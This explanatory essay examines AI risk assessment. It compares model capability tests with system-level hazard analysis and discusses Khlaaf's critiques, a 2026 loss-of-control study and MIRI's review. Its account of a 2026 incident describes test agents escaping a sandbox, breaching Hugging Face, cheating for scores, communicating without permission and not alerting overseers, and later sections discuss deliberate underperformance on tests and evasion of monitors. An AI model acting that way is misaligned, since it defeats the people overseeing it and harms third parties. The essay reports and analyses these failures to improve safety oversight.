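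Current rules let companies set their own limits, as critics complain. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, but it leaves developers to define the thresholds at which a model could pose such a risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks companies to define their own risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. Such a law lets the state punish a company for breaking its own rules, but it does little if those rules are too lax.

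Khlaaf and West's historical argument is weaker. They credit America's nuclear safety thresholds to broad democratic deliberation, but the figure they quote is one engineer's recommendation. They also acknowledge that governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI, so companies cannot have lowered any. They argue more convincingly that existing safety thresholds for weapons and power plants should still apply when those systems include an AI model.

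Another, practical objection is that a regulator can limit deaths from a reactor because its purpose and location are known, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model knows neither in advance. Testing for dangerous capabilities is one of the few useful things the developer can do before release. Khlaaf and West do not reject such tests altogether, but they deny that the tests can replace an assessment of the finished system in its intended use.

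Khlaaf made a similar case to WIRED in November 2026, when the magazine asked ten experts about the dangers of AI. According to the summary in the AI Now Institute's *Press*, she separated real concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and pointed to established methods and standards of risk assessment.

### Evidence, credential and precedent

In their 2025 argument, Khlaaf and West cite the Codex paper only twice. They first list it among attempts to adapt safety practices to AI that failed to establish risk thresholds. They then cite it as an example of how systematic thinking about safety can improve capability evaluations, but add that such evaluations do not identify the hazards of a specific use. They do not use its findings about Codex as evidence against AI companies in either citation. Brundage, one of Khlaaf's co-authors on the Codex paper, helped to develop the approach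 she now opposes by co-writing *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which she and West accuse of confusing safety with capabilities.

Her biography and press coverage cite the Codex work as a credential. It is a good one, since few critics of AI companies have carried out a hazard analysis inside one. But it shows only that she knows the method. Judging whether GPT-5.3-Codex is safe, or whether the industry accepts too much risk, requires other evidence.

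The paper is also hard to cite against model-centred testing, because Khlaaf and colleagues began with the model's capabilities and rated the weapons hazard improbable on that basis alone. But they used capability tests to estimate the probability of harm, not to decide whether the system was safe. They assessed an API that served users, including its interface, documentation and access rules, and ended by asking for continuing evaluation "in specific contexts of use and in the real world". This answers much of the objection, but an API that accepts almost any request has no defined use, so the analysis was incomplete by the standard Khlaaf set out in 2023.

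The 2022 decision rule is harder to reconcile with Khlaaf's later views, because it lets a company's own managers accept a risk to the public, an arrangement she and West condemned in 2025. She may have changed her mind, and the 2025 paper lists the Codex framework among the works that left thresholds unsettled.

The paper is more useful to critics as a precedent, because Khlaaf and colleagues considered bias, law, jobs and weapons in a single analysis of a language model, estimated the probability of harm, and wrote down the scores at which operations should stop. A company that now calls such an analysis impossible would have to explain what has changed. It is a weaker precedent for acting on the results. Under the paper's own rule, the initial scores for biased and buggy code meant stopping operations at once, but they do not mention OpenAI stopping anything.

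## Whether system-level analysis finds what tests of models miss

Khlaaf's case for assessing a product in its intended use depends on the claim that examining the whole system reveals hazards that capability evaluations miss. A fair test would give the same AI product to two teams. One would test only the model, while the other would study the model together with its users, software and managers. Researchers would then compare which team's list of hazards better matched what later went wrong.

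Nobody appears to have compared what system-level analysis finds with what tests of models find. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes effects on users, systems and society as neglected in the research, and that neglect may be one reason. The best available evidence is an accident at an AI company and a study of a hypothetical AI company.

### Three methods applied to a coding agent

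In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues described a hypothetical company whose engineers use an AI agent to write the company's own software. They based the company on laws and on documents published by real AI developers. They asked how people there might lose control of the agent, meaning that they could no longer check, undo or stop its changes in time to prevent serious harm. They gave the company reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, limits on what the agent could run, and human review of its code, and then looked for what could still go wrong.

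Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) suits a system that outsiders know mainly from documents. For each action in the documents, the analyst asks who takes it, how that person learns whether it worked, and whether it clashes with someone else's job. The analysis found about 50 points that were missing or unclear. The published material was fairly detailed about monitoring and access controls but vague about who was in charge. It mentioned an ability to pause or restrict a model but named nobody with the authority to do so. A senior safety officer could approve a temporary deployment before an audit was complete, but nobody had a matching power to scale back a deployment. Real companies may have such people without saying so publicly.

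In Leveson's STPA, analysts start from a loss and work back to the decisions that could cause it. Here the loss was the company losing control over its own code. One of the eight hazards that could lead to it was that the safeguards did not match the model's actual abilities, which might happen if the company installed a stronger model without changing its monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues turned this hazard into a requirement that safeguards always match the model's abilities. If they no longer do, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.

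They then drew a diagram of who controls whom, with the safety team at the top, followed by the engineers, the agent and the code. For each order in the diagram, they considered what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it when it was not needed, gave it at the wrong time, or ended it too soon or too late. For example, the safety team's order to shut down a running agent is useless if it comes after the agent has done the damage.

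The last step was to explain why the order might come late. The warning might be stuck in a queue or buried among routine alerts, or the safety team might see the danger but have to wait for approval. Other automated systems might also have picked up the agent's output before the shutdown. In each case, every component can work as designed and the company can still lose control. The delay is realistic because Anthropic and OpenAI have both described reviewing agents' sessions after they end, and some sessions last a day.

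With the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts ask whether ordinary variations in people's work can add up to harm even if every control works. Carlucci and colleagues found four ways this could happen:

- Over several months, managers allow exceptions to the access rules and remove alerts that have never caught anything, while the same few reviewers face more and more code. Each decision is sensible, but together they weaken all the controls at once.
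- A new model arrives overnight, while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- Code written by the agent gradually fills the tests and documentation that people use to judge its later work.
- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and checks whether the two agree, instead of judging the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that model tests would have missed all their findings, but they did not run any for comparison. For findings about who has the authority to shut the model down, the claim is true almost by definition, because a test of the model could not show this. It is less clear that such findings required three formal methods, since an experienced manager might also have asked who could stop the agent.

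The researchers also did not confirm that any of the hazards exists at a real company. FRAM is designed for observing people at work, but they had only documents about how the work should be done. A language model drafted about 250 explanations for the unsafe orders, and a second copy of the model grouped these explanations into 35 types. The researchers call the results a list of candidates and accept that other analysts would have produced a different list.

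### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their cybersecurity skills got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had relaxed some of its usual safeguards for this capability evaluation. A high score would have shown that the models were good at attacking software, but not whether anyone was watching the test or would stop it in time.

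In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Khlaaf said that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. It had given the agents an impossible task and the ability to attack computer systems, then put them in an insecure environment without monitoring them. She had already told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that sandboxes were "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect their high-risk systems from the internet.

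She also rejects the idea that the agents went rogue. She argues that they were pursuing a goal OpenAI had trained them to pursue, and that they worked together because AI companies build agents to collaborate. Some of their more dramatic messages may have imitated old hacker forums in the training data. She thinks talk of autonomy or intent benefits OpenAI by making the models look powerful and the company less responsible. A commentary in Lawfare similarly criticized the apology in OpenAI's first statement for also serving as an advertisement.

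OpenAI later named both kinds of cause in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It identified four forms of misalignment: the agents cheated to raise their scores, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. It also admitted that it had not given the models the protections it uses for customers, and had not run the monitors that read models' written reasoning on these tests. It said the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because by August OpenAI had studied the incident and knew what to look for.

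The response was slow as well. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, pieced together the dates from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
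| 5 July | Another alert revealed a serious compromise of an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after partial repairs |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI shut down the research models |
| 29 July | OpenAI found one last copy still running |

This is very close to the late shutdown order in the STPA example. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, so the warning did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve its restart. A month before the intrusion, Carlucci and colleagues had found no such authority described in companies' published documents.

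The dates also show that Khlaaf overstates her case when she says there was no monitoring. Some monitors worked, but the people who received the alerts let the tests continue or resumed them too soon. This failure is stronger evidence for system-level analysis than a missing monitor would be, because more monitors would not have fixed it.

The incident does not count as a successful prediction by the June study, however. The study offered 35 general explanations, at least one of which would fit almost any accident. The researchers also assumed that monitors covered the agents, but the July tests ran without the main monitors. They had discarded a scenario in which data left the company as a side effect of an agent's work, because they considered it unrealistic with the safeguards they had assumed. An analyst inside OpenAI could have checked which safeguards were running.

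### Whether the models' intent matters

The criticism of OpenAI's engineering holds whether or not the models had intentions. OpenAI was reckless to test their hacking skills without proper monitoring if they had goals of their own, and careless with dangerous software if they were only following their training. Khlaaf made much the same point to PBS, saying that a company would not deploy its models this way if it truly believed they had intent.

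But poor engineering does not show that the models lacked intent, and their behaviour still needs an explanation. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents often recognised that hacking real companies had nothing to do with their task, and most continued anyway. None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI. Khlaaf replies that a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to what happened.

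The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The 2021 Codex paper's definition of misalignment doesn't mention intent, so Khlaaf could accept OpenAI's four patterns as descriptions of behaviour without accepting that the agents meant any harm. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, combines the two explanations in NYU's *What Went Wrong*. He says that models pursue a goal by any available means unless someone trains them otherwise, and that competition gives companies little reason to add controls voluntarily.

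The independent evidence is mostly about the models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate, but only for the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). As Nguyen and colleagues point out, METR's report did not cover how well the safeguards worked. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to read the material, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They don't believe that agent deceived them but cannot be certain.

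The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account of its safeguards. Khlaaf wants compulsory audits of a company's practices as well as its models, done by auditors the company does not choose. Carlucci and colleagues suggest which records to examine, such as how long staff take to act on an alert and how many exceptions they have made to the sandbox rules. A summary would be public, and an auditor would see the full data in confidence.

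### Objections to system-level analysis

Engineers cannot easily estimate probabilities for a technology this new, as Leveson argued in her criticism of risk matrices. Carlucci and colleagues agree. They found no accepted way to divide a loss of control into steps whose probabilities someone could estimate, and no catastrophic cases have occurred from which to calculate a rate. Tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are also too immature to provide the probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues therefore left probabilities out, as STPA and FRAM allow.

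This is a drawback, because a safety team that can address only five of the 35 explanations gets no help in choosing them. The researchers leave that ranking to people inside a company, who have incident records. OpenAI, for example, has reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months of monitoring its coding agents. The objection applies more strongly to Khlaaf's demand for risk thresholds, since nobody can tell whether a product is below a limit without some estimate of its risk.

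A general-purpose model has no fixed use to analyse, but this matters less when an AI company uses the model internally than when millions of customers use it. The 2026 study examined one use, writing a company's own software. The July test was also a specific use, for which OpenAI chose the task, tools and environment. The lack of a fixed use therefore doesn't excuse a developer from analysing its own tests or its own engineers' use of a model.

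Even a well-defined use can change while the model is working. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh (*When the sandbox won't hold*, 2026) that OpenAI had relied on an assessment made at the start of the test. He said that an agent can gain new abilities during a long task, and that each change should lead to a new assessment of whether the work should continue. This would be a lot of work for people to do alone, so it would probably require automated monitoring.

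The hardest objection to answer is that some failures start in the model's own behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that it is a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. She said agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find gaps in the security. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, a trend that a diagram of the company's controls would not have shown.

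Carlucci and colleagues concede that FRAM does not cover an agent that works to evade its monitors, because the method assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. They recommend using their methods in addition to model tests. The STPA example shows why both are necessary, since a company cannot match its safeguards to a model's abilities without measuring those abilities.

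After the incident, OpenAI created a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT. Because the result depended heavily on the system around the model, a score from one setting may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in another. The surrounding system does not solve the problem by itself, since even a much lower rate could mean several attempts when thousands of agents are running.

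Khlaaf told Booth that AI companies should put more effort into helping defenders, for example by detecting attacks and repairing flaws. She said that finding a flaw can help both sides, but building a way to exploit it helps only attackers. Her approach aims to reduce the danger at its source, which fits the military standard's preference for removing a hazard over guarding against it. But it would not deal with cheating in other kinds of task, so companies would still need to test for that.

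### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review

Some people who take the danger of autonomous AI much more seriously than Khlaaf does are just as critical of how companies manage risk. In April 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The review represents its authors' views and not necessarily MIRI's. At least the first three companies have since revised their frameworks, so some of the review's details are out of date.

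Collman and colleagues found that none of the five companies stated how much residual risk it would accept or had a process for estimating probabilities. They wanted each company to publish its estimates of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the chance that its tests would miss a dangerous ability. They stressed total risk because a list of known risks leaves out risks nobody has thought of. Anthropic, for instance, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough, but it also promised to show that it was not overlooking any substantial threat.

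Much of this matches Khlaaf and West's argument about risk thresholds, including the unfavourable comparison with the nuclear industry. Khlaaf told PBS that she had never seen AI companies or AI safety labs propose regulation at the level of nuclear power. Collman and colleagues come close to proposing it, since they want companies to show their estimates to regulators who can halt dangerous research.

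Collman and colleagues disagree with Khlaaf about what could go wrong. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. They do not believe that engineers at AI companies can devise adequate safeguards against a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Khlaaf expects disasters to come from negligence. She points out that the reactor at Chernobyl ran out of control, though nobody thinks it was intelligent. She therefore wants companies to apply proven engineering methods and stop building harmful capabilities, while Collman and colleagues want them to halt any development whose total risk exceeds its benefits.

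The disagreement also affects how much anyone can trust an assessment. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to underperform deliberately on tests, which a reactor cannot do. If they are right, a system-level analysis that uses the test results will also be too optimistic. The problem remains even if Khlaaf is right to reject attributing intent to models, because training could teach a model to do badly on certain tests without giving it any wish to deceive.

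Collman and colleagues' demand that companies publish an estimate, even a guess, so that others can challenge it is also open to criticism. Carlucci and colleagues declined to publish estimates because figures based on public documents would look more reliable than they were. A company could make better estimates from its own incident records, but those would cover only the kinds of failure it had already seen, and Collman and colleagues worry most about the kinds it has not seen.
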